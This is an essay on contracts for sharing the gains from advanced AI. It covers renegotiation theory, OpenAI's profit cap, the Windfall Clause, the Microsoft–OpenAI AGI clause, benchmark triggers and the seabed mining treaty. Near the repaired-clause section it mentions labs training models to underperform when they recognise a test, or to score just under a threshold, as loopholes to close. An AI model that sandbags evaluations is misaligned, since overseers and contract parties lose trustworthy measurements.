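In an earlier example, two companies agreed that the winner of a 100-unit prize would keep 75 units and the loser would get 25, which left each with some reason to pay for research. Suppose both are risk-averse, with square-root utility. Once they have done the research, but before either knows who has won, the uneven split only exposes them to risk. Each values it at about 46.7 units, less than the 50 an even split would guarantee, so both would vote to change the terms. But if they had expected that vote, neither would have had a reason to do the research.

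Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) studied this problem in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, for an employer who cannot see how hard a risk-averse worker tries. The employer ties pay to results to encourage effort. After the work is done, but before the results arrive, the employer can offer a fixed payment slightly below the worker's expected pay, and the worker accepts it to avoid the risk. A worker who expects this offer has no reason to try hard, so the employer can never be certain of getting high effort. Instead, the worker slacks off often enough that the employer hesitates to make the offer.

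The result depends on who proposes the new contract. Wickelgren's *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (2003) reports that other economists found the original incentives can survive if the worker makes the offer. Executive pay also offers some loose support. Fudenberg and Tirole's 1988 working paper suggests that renegotiation may help explain why a retired executive's pay often doesn't depend on the company's later performance, even when that performance would reveal whether the executive had made good decisions.

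A sharing agreement might promise a larger share to whichever of two labs took more care over safety. That promise would be weakest between the end of training and the first years of use, when the safety work is over but nobody knows how well it was done. Both labs might then prefer to replace it with guaranteed shares. If they did, the public would lose the benefit of the incentive without having a say.

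The parties may also want to change the form of a payment. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* (1990) describes contracts that accept some inefficiency to share risk, and notes that the parties' aims change once they learn how the risk turned out. Suppose the winner must reserve computing capacity for the loser that costs the winner 500 units but is worth only 300 to the loser. Both would prefer 400 units in cash. But if the winner pays in yearly instalments, the loser may have given up chips in its own territory for money the winner can stop sending.

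### Punishments that both sides would forgive

In the village models, the leader keeps paying because a refusal would end sharing for good. But ending sharing would also hurt the party the leader had cheated. In the example with incomes of 100 and 25 units, both companies would be better off if they ignored the refusal and started sharing again. If the leader expects that to happen, the threat of an end to sharing gives it little reason to keep paying.

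Farrell and Maskin therefore proposed a stricter test in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). They call an arrangement "weakly renegotiation-proof" if it is self-enforcing and the parties would never all gain by switching from one part of it to another, such as from a punishment back to normal cooperation. Bernheim and Ray independently published a similar idea that year.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a punishment can pass this test. Each year, two companies decide whether to cooperate by paying what they owe. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A threat never to cooperate again would deter a company from cheating if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. But after one cheated, both would prefer 2 a year to 1, so they would agree to drop the punishment and cooperate again.

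Suppose instead that the cheater has to do a year of penance, cooperating while its victim does not. The first number in each pair in the table is the cheater's payoff and the second is the victim's.

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cheat, then do penance | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cheat, refuse penance for a year, then do it | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

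A company that cheats gains 1 unit now and loses 2 units a year later, so cheating isn't worthwhile if 2δ is at least 1. Putting off the penance brings the same gain and loss, so the arrangement holds whenever δ is at least 0.5. The victim won't offer to forgive the cheater, because it gets 3 units during the penance and would get only 2 without it.

A state that exceeded an agreed limit on AI computing could make amends by switching off some of its chips for a year while its rival kept using all of its own, a penalty the rival would gladly enforce.

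A decisive winner would not do penance, because it no longer needs its rival's cooperation. Let *w* be what a party gets each year when neither side cooperates. Penance means getting 0 for one year and 2 every year after that, so a party accepts it only if 2δ is at least *w*. That requires a δ of at least 0.5 when *w* is 1, and at least 0.75 when *w* is 1.5. Once *w* reaches 2, no realistic amount of patience is enough. For a country that could take nearly everything, *w* would be far above 2.

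Small shares may also be hard to protect. Farrell and Maskin studied two firms that agree to limit competition and divide the profits. For the agreement to be renegotiation-proof, each firm needs more than a ninth of the profits if they compete by choosing how much to produce, and almost a third if they compete on price. A firm with a tiny share has little to lose by cheating. To deter it, its partner would have to push its profit even lower without giving up any of its own large profit, which is difficult when the only punishment is a price war. A 5% floor would be too low in both cases. AI rivals might be able to protect smaller shares, because they could fine a cheater.

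These models still have gaps. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls it a "longstanding challenge" to model renegotiation satisfactorily.

### The race before an agreement expires

The parties could sign for a limited time and agree to negotiate again later. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests a first agreement covering only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. A government unsure what it will want by then might find this easier to accept. The Antarctic Treaty included a provision for review after 30 years, and the paper suggests this may have made the treaty possible for a similar reason.

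But whoever is stronger when the agreement expires will get better terms in the next one, so both sides may race to become stronger before then. Suppose two companies expect gains of 100 units, of which 20 will arrive before the agreement expires. They split those 20 evenly and will divide the other 80 in proportion to what each has spent on becoming stronger. As in the earlier contest for a prize, each spends a quarter of the contested amount, or 20 units, and so ends up with 30 units, compared with 50 under a permanent even split. A short agreement on AI could be even less effective, because most of the gains may come late.

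The companies could reduce this waste by settling part of the next agreement in advance. If they agree to keep half of the later gains under the old split, only 40 units are contested. Each company then spends 10 units and ends up with 40.

A fixed end date also weakens penance. If no agreement follows, nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so both sides cheat. They then have nothing to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An agreement with a 10% chance of ending each year avoids this, because cheating always puts some future cooperation at risk. The parties could also use a rolling term that always has ten years left unless someone gives notice. A leader that gave notice would have to keep sharing for ten more years, during which its lead might disappear.

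### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's profit cap is an example of a promise to share extreme gains that the parties later rewrote. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own everything above the caps (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees, but it also warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

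In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop OpenAI from raising its cap on investors' returns to 1,000 times their investment. At first the cap fell. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately, and by 2021 Altman was describing the multiple as "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The post also mentions a report that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 10 times an investment would reach about 62 times after ten years.

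In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was reconsidering the company's structure. It said investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024). The plan to remove the cap was public by May 2025, when Altman told reporters that demand for AI had been much higher than expected and that access to more capital would make acquisitions easier (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

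OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. Every shareholder now owns ordinary stock that rises in value with the company, without a cap, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

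Delaware's attorney general hired an independent financial adviser before deciding not to object to the deal. In a memorandum with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice (2025) agreed not to object if several conditions were met, including that the deal be financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Both states secured commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the profit cap.

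The nonprofit gave up most of its claim on an enormous success in return for a guaranteed share of a smaller one. Suppose the caps had allowed investors and employees a total of $1 trillion. The table excludes the extra shares the Foundation might receive after 15 years.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
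| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The ordinary stock was still in place in 2026. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held shares worth about $140 billion and rights to further shares worth about $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as Grinstein (2026) reports in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*.

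### Whether the theory explains the change

OpenAI promised to give away extreme profits when they seemed remote, and replaced the promise when they became easier to imagine, which fits the theory. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI threatened to break its promise. Nobody had won the race either, since Google took the top position on Epoch's index three weeks after the recapitalization.

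OpenAI's need for capital explains the timing better. New investors had not agreed to the 2019 terms and could put their money elsewhere. If their money made the company much more valuable, the nonprofit could end up with more despite having a less generous claim. A promise to give away future profits comes under pressure well before anyone wins, because a company that needs money wants to sell those profits to investors.

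Some existing investors may have had leverage too. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* forecast that investors would waive repayment of $26.6 billion by OpenAI in return for the end of the caps. If they made that trade, they must have thought profits had a real chance of exceeding the caps, since removing a cap that nobody would reach is worth nothing.

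The nonprofit's consent is also weaker evidence of a fair bargain than a rival's would have been. The public stood to benefit from the old promise but had no vote, and the nonprofit's board was responsible for the company that wanted the change. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She could block a bad deal, but she had no money of her own at stake. A competitor entitled to half of the excess profits would probably have demanded a high price to give them up.

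### Making the terms harder to rewrite

A review clause should limit what the parties can change. OpenAI's 2019 wording largely let OpenAI decide what could change. A stronger clause would let the winner propose a different form of payment but not a lower value, and would keep the old terms in force if talks failed. This would protect the loser from a winner that exploits vague wording, but not from one that could break the agreement without serious consequences.

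The parties could also require a third party's consent to changes. This is especially useful for safety terms and punishments, which the two sides might otherwise agree to drop. OpenAI's memorandum with California has some protections of this kind. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before approving. Neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes.

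However, the right to notice carries no veto, and the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board give up the special shares that secure its control. In September 2026 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, according to the critics' group Not For Private Gain (2026). The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the nonprofit's safety committee. He testified that the committee had formally asked for delays to two model releases and had met no resistance, so at least some of the nonprofit's powers work in practice.

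Two rival states have no higher authority, such as an attorney general, to block changes to their agreement. They could instead promise part of the gains to other countries and require those countries' consent to any change. Countries that would lose money from a change have a better reason to refuse it than a neutral observer does. But the winner could ignore their refusal if it no longer needed them.

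Transferring assets early gives the recipient something before the winner is strong enough to renegotiate. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, presented the company's recapitalization as giving its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, major resources "before AGI arrives". The Foundation made only about $41 million in grants in 2025, but in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would come from new shares or from existing ones, which could include the Foundation's.

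A company cannot simply stop honoring shares that someone else owns, although it can dilute them by issuing more. The recipient usually has to accept a smaller claim in return for this security. Even in the $10 trillion case, the nonprofit's shares would have been worth more on average than the old promise unless the chance of OpenAI keeping that promise in full was above about 29%.

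## Terms that depend on capability milestones

A company that would refuse to give away 5% of its shares today might promise 5% of its profits in any year when those profits exceed a trillion dollars. This is a contingent term, a clause whose obligations depend on a specified later event. If AI turns out to be an ordinary industry and the company's profits never reach that level, it owes nothing.

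Contingent terms also let parties with different forecasts reach agreement. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI company will one day earn $2 trillion in a year, while the company's directors put the chance at 1%. The government offers permits worth $5 billion to the company. The directors would refuse to pay $10 billion for them now, but they might promise $200 billion if the company ever earns that much, because they would expect the promise to cost $2 billion on average. The government would value the same promise at $20 billion, so both sides would expect to gain.

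A conditional payment makes agreement easier only when the side that would pay is the one that doubts the event will happen. If the leader has to pay and both rivals are optimistic about leading, agreement becomes harder, because each expects to pay more than it receives. They will sign only if they are risk-averse enough to accept that expected loss.

### What makes a trigger usable

A trigger in an AI agreement needs to be an event that both parties can observe, that neither can manipulate, and that a judge they agreed on beforehand can rule on. Some farmers buy insurance with this kind of trigger, which pays out when a nearby weather station records too little rain. The farmer and the insurer can both read the gauge, neither can control the rainfall, and the weather service can settle disputes about the figure.

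In AI, the parties to an agreement control most of the measurements that would show whether a milestone has been reached. A lab knows what its best model can do long before outsiders do, and it may not want a rival to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models, but they abandoned the plan after it had reached the contracts stage, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Without such access, a company that is owed money when its rival reaches a milestone might have to rely on the rival to report it.

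How a party would cheat depends on whether it would pay or receive something when a milestone is reached. A lab that must pay once its model reaches a certain score has a reason to test the model badly or not at all, while a lab that would receive something at that score has a reason to tune its model to the test.

### What a company would owe under the Windfall Clause

The most detailed contingent term for AI is the one that O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause*. The race models of the clause assume that the winner gives away a fixed share of its prize, but the original proposal works more like an income tax. A company's payment depends on its yearly profit before tax as a share of world output:

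| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion, a total of $209 billion, or about 10% of its profit. A company with a profit of $20 trillion would owe $9 billion, $1.8 trillion and $5 trillion on the three higher brackets, a total of about $6.8 trillion, or 34%.

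Because the brackets depend on world output, the clause adjusts to economic growth. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a company would owe $488 billion on a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect the world to produce $268 trillion. In a $100 trillion economy, the company would owe $809 billion on the same profit, because that profit would be a much larger share of world output.

When a company's profit passes 1% of world output, the 20% rate applies only to the profit above that line, so earning more never leaves the company with less. This removes the incentive to keep profits just below a threshold.

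The 1% bracket raises little money, but a company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to tell a court that it never meant to be bound. The payments also give the charity that receives them some practice while the stakes are low. O'Keefe and colleagues think profits are unlikely to jump from the lowest bracket to the third. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above 0.1% of world output, and they found no company in history that had reached 1%. However, a company whose profits tripled every year would go from 0.1% to 1% in about two years, so the practice period could be short.

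### Whether the clause would hold up in court

American directors have to act in the interests of their shareholders, which could conflict with promising a large sum to charity, but courts have been tolerant of corporate giving. O'Keefe said in a talk on the project that shareholders had challenged it in seven cases and the courts had allowed it every time. Companies usually justify their gifts by saying they improve relations with the public, the government and their own employees.

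The legal argument also relies on the clause being cheap when a company signs it. If directors put the chance of a $2 trillion profit at 0.1% a year, the clause costs about $0.2 billion a year on average. If they put it at 10%, it costs about $21 billion, and shareholders have much more reason to complain. The argument was therefore stronger in 2020 than it is now for companies that investors value at over $1 trillion, which is another reason to sign early.

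Once a company has signed, the organisation that distributes the money could sue for payment because it is the other party to the contract. If the recipient were a competitor instead of a charity, the directors would need a different justification for the agreement. They would probably have to show that the competitor's promise to pay their company was worth as much as their company's promise to pay the competitor.

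### Profits that move or never appear

A company could avoid the clause by moving its profits to an affiliate that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring a single set of accounts for the whole group, or writing the clause to cover every affiliate.

It's harder to stop a company from spending the money. Suppose a company has $3 trillion left after its other costs and spends $2.2 trillion of it renting computing capacity to build its next models. Its profit falls to $0.8 trillion, and the payment it owes falls from $409 billion to $7 billion. It might do this without intending to cheat. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". A leading lab could do this for years and grow far more powerful without reporting a windfall.

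O'Keefe and colleagues consider using a company's market value instead, since managers who pushed it down would anger their shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it had made none. They also suggest that the company could promise to give a charity new shares once profits or market value passed a set level.

Some gains may never come as money. O'Keefe mentions that shareholders might receive vouchers for a company's services, and that a company might come to be run for its insiders' benefit. He thinks the clause could cover benefits other than money, though someone would have to put a price on them. It would be even harder to charge a company for political influence it gained by using its AI.

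No AI company appears to have adopted the clause. O'Keefe said in 2019 that his group had pitched it informally in a few places and received generally positive reactions. OpenAI's profit cap, which the company has since removed, was the nearest equivalent.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a promise that depended on technical progress rather than profit. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it expected that the promise would typically apply once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

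The promise addresses the danger of a close race more directly than a payment would, but its trigger has none of the three properties. The trigger is a forecast about a rival's work, much of which is secret. OpenAI decides whether the rival is safe enough to deserve help, so it can always find a reason to refuse. The charter doesn't name a judge, and a rival who thought the time had come could do little except ask OpenAI to keep its promise.

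By the autumn of 2026, a rival could have made a reasonable case that the condition held. Anthropic had held the record on Epoch's index over the summer. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the GPT-6 Astra launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). If Astra was that close to AGI, a lab with models about as good probably had a better-than-even chance of reaching it within two years. But OpenAI could have replied that it got there first, and its promise covers only a project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does.

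OpenAI seems to have moved away from its promise to step aside. Altman's statement of principles, published on 26 April 2026, says only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) noted that the new document leaves the promise out. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the promise may formally stand.

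### How Microsoft and OpenAI gave up on defining AGI

The day after Altman published the principles, OpenAI and Microsoft ended the best-known capability trigger in the industry (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is too vague to settle a dispute about billions of dollars.

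The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between the companies had replaced this with a number. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This test is less precise than it looks, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits. OpenAI could have claimed success years before the money came in, and Microsoft could have disagreed. The number also has little to do with general intelligence, since Apple earned more than half as much in 2018 alone, mostly by selling phones.

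In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the rate at 20%, so on annual revenue of $100 billion, verification would have saved OpenAI $20 billion a year. Microsoft would have had an equally strong reason to dispute the panel's finding.

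Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The fixed date is a useful safeguard because it limits the damage if the experts never agree.

In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed, but two months later they abandoned both. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Willison concludes from the wording about technology progress that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and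 Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

The change gave each company something besides certainty, so it doesn't prove that the old trigger was unworkable. Still, the two close partners had nearly seven years to find a workable test for AGI, and they chose calendar dates and a sum of money instead. They also avoided a likely dispute. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the same month that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Leaving these out does no harm in an interview, but under the 2025 terms a formal declaration would have sent the question to the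 panel.

### What happens when a test score decides

A test score seems more objective than an opinion about whether AGI has arrived. ARC-AGI-3 is a good candidate for a milestone because outsiders run it and its puzzle games are unfamiliar. The games come with no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when it launched the test in March, people could solve every game and leading AI models scored under 1%.

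Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score came from the standard harness, which is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The higher score came from an adapter for OpenAI's models, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

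The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. On the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". Constantin also found that many reports, including one from the same outlet, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had taken the test on the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9%. If the score had triggered a payment from OpenAI, the company would have had a strong reason to prefer the 62.7%.

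The gap remained in November. ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) show GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup. The choice of setup could therefore change which company had to pay. With a threshold of 75%, OpenAI would have had to pay from September if the contract allowed the adapter. If the contract required the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have been below the threshold in November, but Anthropic would have owed money for Fable 5.2.

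The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but a company will sell its model with whatever software makes it work best, so the higher score is probably the better guide to what the company stands to gain. Neither score is strong evidence of who is winning the race, since a model can master unfamiliar games without earning its owner money. ARC Prize uses the test to measure the remaining gap between AI and general intelligence, and did not claim that Astra had reached AGI.

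### Drafting a clause and repairing it

Suppose two AI companies want to insure each other and begin with this sentence:

> If a party's AI model scores 85% or more on ARC-AGI-3, that party will pay the other party 5% of its profits every year from then on.

A company that wanted to avoid paying could insist on the standard harness. It could keep its best model for its own researchers and never submit it, or train the model to score 84%. If it did pass 85%, it could move its profits to an affiliate or spend them on computing capacity. It could also argue that the test was flawed, and the clause names nobody to settle the dispute. The clause would also be unfair to an honest company, which might have to start paying while it was still in a close race and had gained nothing from its high score.

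A better version separates the test of capability from the payment:

Two AI developers could agree to have an evaluator they both choose test each developer's most capable model, released or not, every three months. The evaluator would run private tests using a standard setup and one that the developer supplies, and the higher score would count. When either developer's model passes an agreed score, or on 1 January 2030 if neither has, a joint auditor would start inspecting the yearly accounts of both developers and all their affiliates. From then on, each developer would pay the other 5% of its yearly profit above 0.1% of world output. Profit would include the market value of any services or computing capacity that a developer gives its owners or staff, and any spending on computing capacity beyond half of its revenue. If a developer refused a test, inspections would start at once. If it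 refused an inspection, it would pay what the auditor estimates it owes. Each developer would name one arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. The three would settle disputes and replace tests that have become too easy, and the existing terms would apply until they decide.

A high score now leads only to an inspection, so the companies have less reason to dispute the result and a misleading score does little damage. The payment starts from zero and rises with profit, so neither company gains by stopping just short of a threshold. The 2030 date is modeled on the safeguard in Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 agreement.

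The wider definition of profit also makes it harder for a company to hide its gains by spending them. Suppose that world output is $100 trillion and that a company has revenue of $3 trillion and spends $2.2 trillion on computing capacity, its only cost. Under an ordinary definition of profit, it would owe 5% of $0.7 trillion, or $35 billion. Under the repaired clause, the $0.7 trillion of spending beyond half of revenue also counts as profit, so the payment doubles to $70 billion.

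If both companies do well, their payments partly cancel out. If one made $3 trillion in profit and the other made $1 trillion, the first would owe $145 billion and the second $45 billion, so the first would pay a net $100 billion.

The repaired clause still depends on the evaluator knowing that a model exists. A lab could train one in secret, or teach a model to do badly when it recognises a test. The auditor could compare each lab's computing bills with the models it submitted, which would expose a large hidden project but perhaps not a small one. Companies might find a neutral evaluator easier to accept than each other's staff. The signatories of the White House Accord have already agreed to let an outside auditor or evaluator check their internal controls, though not for a rival's benefit.

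### Choosing a trigger for companies and for states

Each kind of trigger suits a different job:

| Trigger | How a party could get around it | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Move it, spend it or take the gain in another form | Payments between companies |
| Computing capacity | Find better methods, or use hidden or rented chips | Early warning, especially between states |
| Test score | Withhold the model, or tune it to score high or low | Starting inspections or talks |
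| Expert panel | Lobby the experts or keep evidence from them | Disputes that no number can settle |

Profit is the best basis for payments between companies because accountants already measure it and it shows whether there is anything to share. Profit is nearly useless as a basis for payments between governments, because a state that used AI to disable its rival's weapons would have won the race without earning a profit.

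Computing capacity gives an earlier signal, and large data centers are hard to hide. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set a ceiling on the computing capacity Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone had officially declared AGI. The ceiling was well above what training runs used at the time. A fixed ceiling goes out of date, however. If better methods halved the capacity needed for a given result every year, after three years a lab could get the same result with an eighth of the capacity and stay well below the ceiling. A treaty would need a limit that fell on a schedule, or a panel with the power to lower it.

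An expert panel can respond to events that nobody foresaw when the parties signed, but it takes time to decide and can judge only what the parties let it see. It is better suited to settling disputes over a profit figure or a test score than to serving as the trigger.

The timing of a trigger matters most when the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage. By the time profits or an expert panel had confirmed such a lead, the loser would have no way to collect. Computing capacity and test scores can provide a warning while both sides can still retaliate, but they will sometimes produce false alarms when no decisive lead is coming. Two governments could tolerate false alarms that led only to inspections or a temporary limit on computing capacity, but they would be much less likely to sign if a false alarm could require them to give up half of their gains.

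## Treaties made before the winners of a resource were known

No treaty divides the gains from AI, but governments have several times agreed on rules for a resource before anyone had exploited it. The longest record is for metals on the deep ocean floor. These treaties are weaker evidence than they seem that states will agree to share gains before knowing who will get them, because many of the states that negotiated them already had a good idea of who would gain.

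### Who expected to mine the deep seabed

Manganese nodules are lumps of metal, rich in nickel, copper and cobalt, that lie on the ocean floor. Many are beyond any country's jurisdiction. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, called on the UN to reserve this part of the seabed as "the common heritage of mankind".

*Law in the Making* (Richardson, 1981) describes the legal dispute behind the phrase. Countries that hoped to mine argued that the nodules, like fish, belonged to no one, so anyone could take them. Developing countries argued that the nodules belonged to everyone, so nobody could take them until all had agreed on rules. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, to call for a halt to seabed mining until there was an international system to govern it. The United States voted against it.

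It was fairly clear who would mine the seabed first. At a U.S. congressional hearing in the mid-1970s, the subcommittee's chairman said that American firms already had a technological lead. One of them, Deepsea Ventures, had asked the State Department in 1974 to recognise its exclusive right to 60,000 square kilometres of ocean floor, but the department refused. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco sorted the countries that wanted a say into those that wanted to mine, those that wanted to stop or delay mining, and those that wanted a share of the benefits.

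The parties were mainly uncertain about whether mining would be profitable, but they could guess which countries would lead it. The United States therefore had little reason to insure itself against losing, because countries such as Malta were not going to outcompete it.

### The 1982 bargain

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea began in 1973 and produced a convention in 1982. Part XI, which covers the deep seabed, set up an International Seabed Authority to control mining on behalf of all member states. Developing countries had wanted the Authority to do all the mining itself, while Western governments had wanted it to do little more than issue licences and collect fees.

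They settled on a "parallel system", which several developing countries had suggested and the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, formally proposed in 1976. Companies with a government sponsor would mine some sites, and the Enterprise, a company owned by the Authority, would get an equal number.

A company that wanted to mine the seabed had to find an area large enough for two mines. The International Seabed Authority then chose which part to reserve for the Enterprise, its own mining arm, or for developing countries. Suppose a company could draw the boundary so that the two parts were worth 100 and 60, or so that each was worth 80. If the Authority could tell which part was worth more, it would take the 100 and leave the company with 60, so the company would do better to divide the area equally. Everyone knew who would be mining, but the company didn't know which part it would keep.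 A leading AI lab could similarly divide its planned data centers into two lots and let a rival choose one, although the lab would know much more than the rival about what each lot could do.

Developing countries also won several promises that went beyond money:

- member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine;
- mining companies could have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms;
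- a ceiling on production, tied to growth in the world's use of nickel, would protect countries that mined the same metals on land;
- a conference would review the whole system 15 years after commercial mining began.

### Payments that rose with a mine's profits

The negotiators could not agree on how profitable a seabed mine would be. *Financial Arrangements*, a talk published in 1979 by Pal, the secretary of the group that negotiated the payments, explains why experts couldn't settle the question. The return a company needed depended on its debts, its cash and its view of the risks. Developing countries said that an international authority would be safer to deal with than an unstable national government. The miners replied that the Authority was new and that nobody knew how it would behave. Another speaker on Pal's panel pointed out that US Treasury bills paid about 10% with no risk, so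 investors in a risky mine would hope for 25% or 30%.

A fixed royalty would have been the simplest charge. Industrial countries objected that a company would owe it even in a year when it lost money. They wanted the Authority to share the risk by taking a share of any profits instead. But the Authority also needed some money early on. The 1981 draft combined small fixed charges and a royalty on sales with a much larger share of profits.

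The table gives the rates that Richardson reports. They were lower until a company had recovered its investment.

| | Before the company recovers its investment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty on the value of the metals | 2% | 4%, or 2% in a year when the return is below 15% |
| Share of profit up to a 10% return | 35% | 40% |
| Share of profit between 10% and 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Share of profit above 20% | 50% | 70% |

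Sebenius, in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, argues that agreements were possible because the parties differed in their expectations and their attitudes to time and risk. The profit share illustrates this. Suppose a company has invested $300 million in the mining part of a project and has since recovered it. In a poor year it earns a 10% return, or $30 million, and pays a profit share of $12 million. In a good year it earns 30%, or $90 million, and pays $48 million.

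Suppose the company thinks that four years in five will be poor, while the developing countries think that four in five will be good. The company expects to pay an average of $19.2 million a year, and the developing countries expect to receive $40.8 million. Both prefer these terms to a fixed charge of $30 million, which would also take everything the company earned in a poor year. As with other contingent terms, the side that would pay thinks a good outcome is less likely than the other side does.

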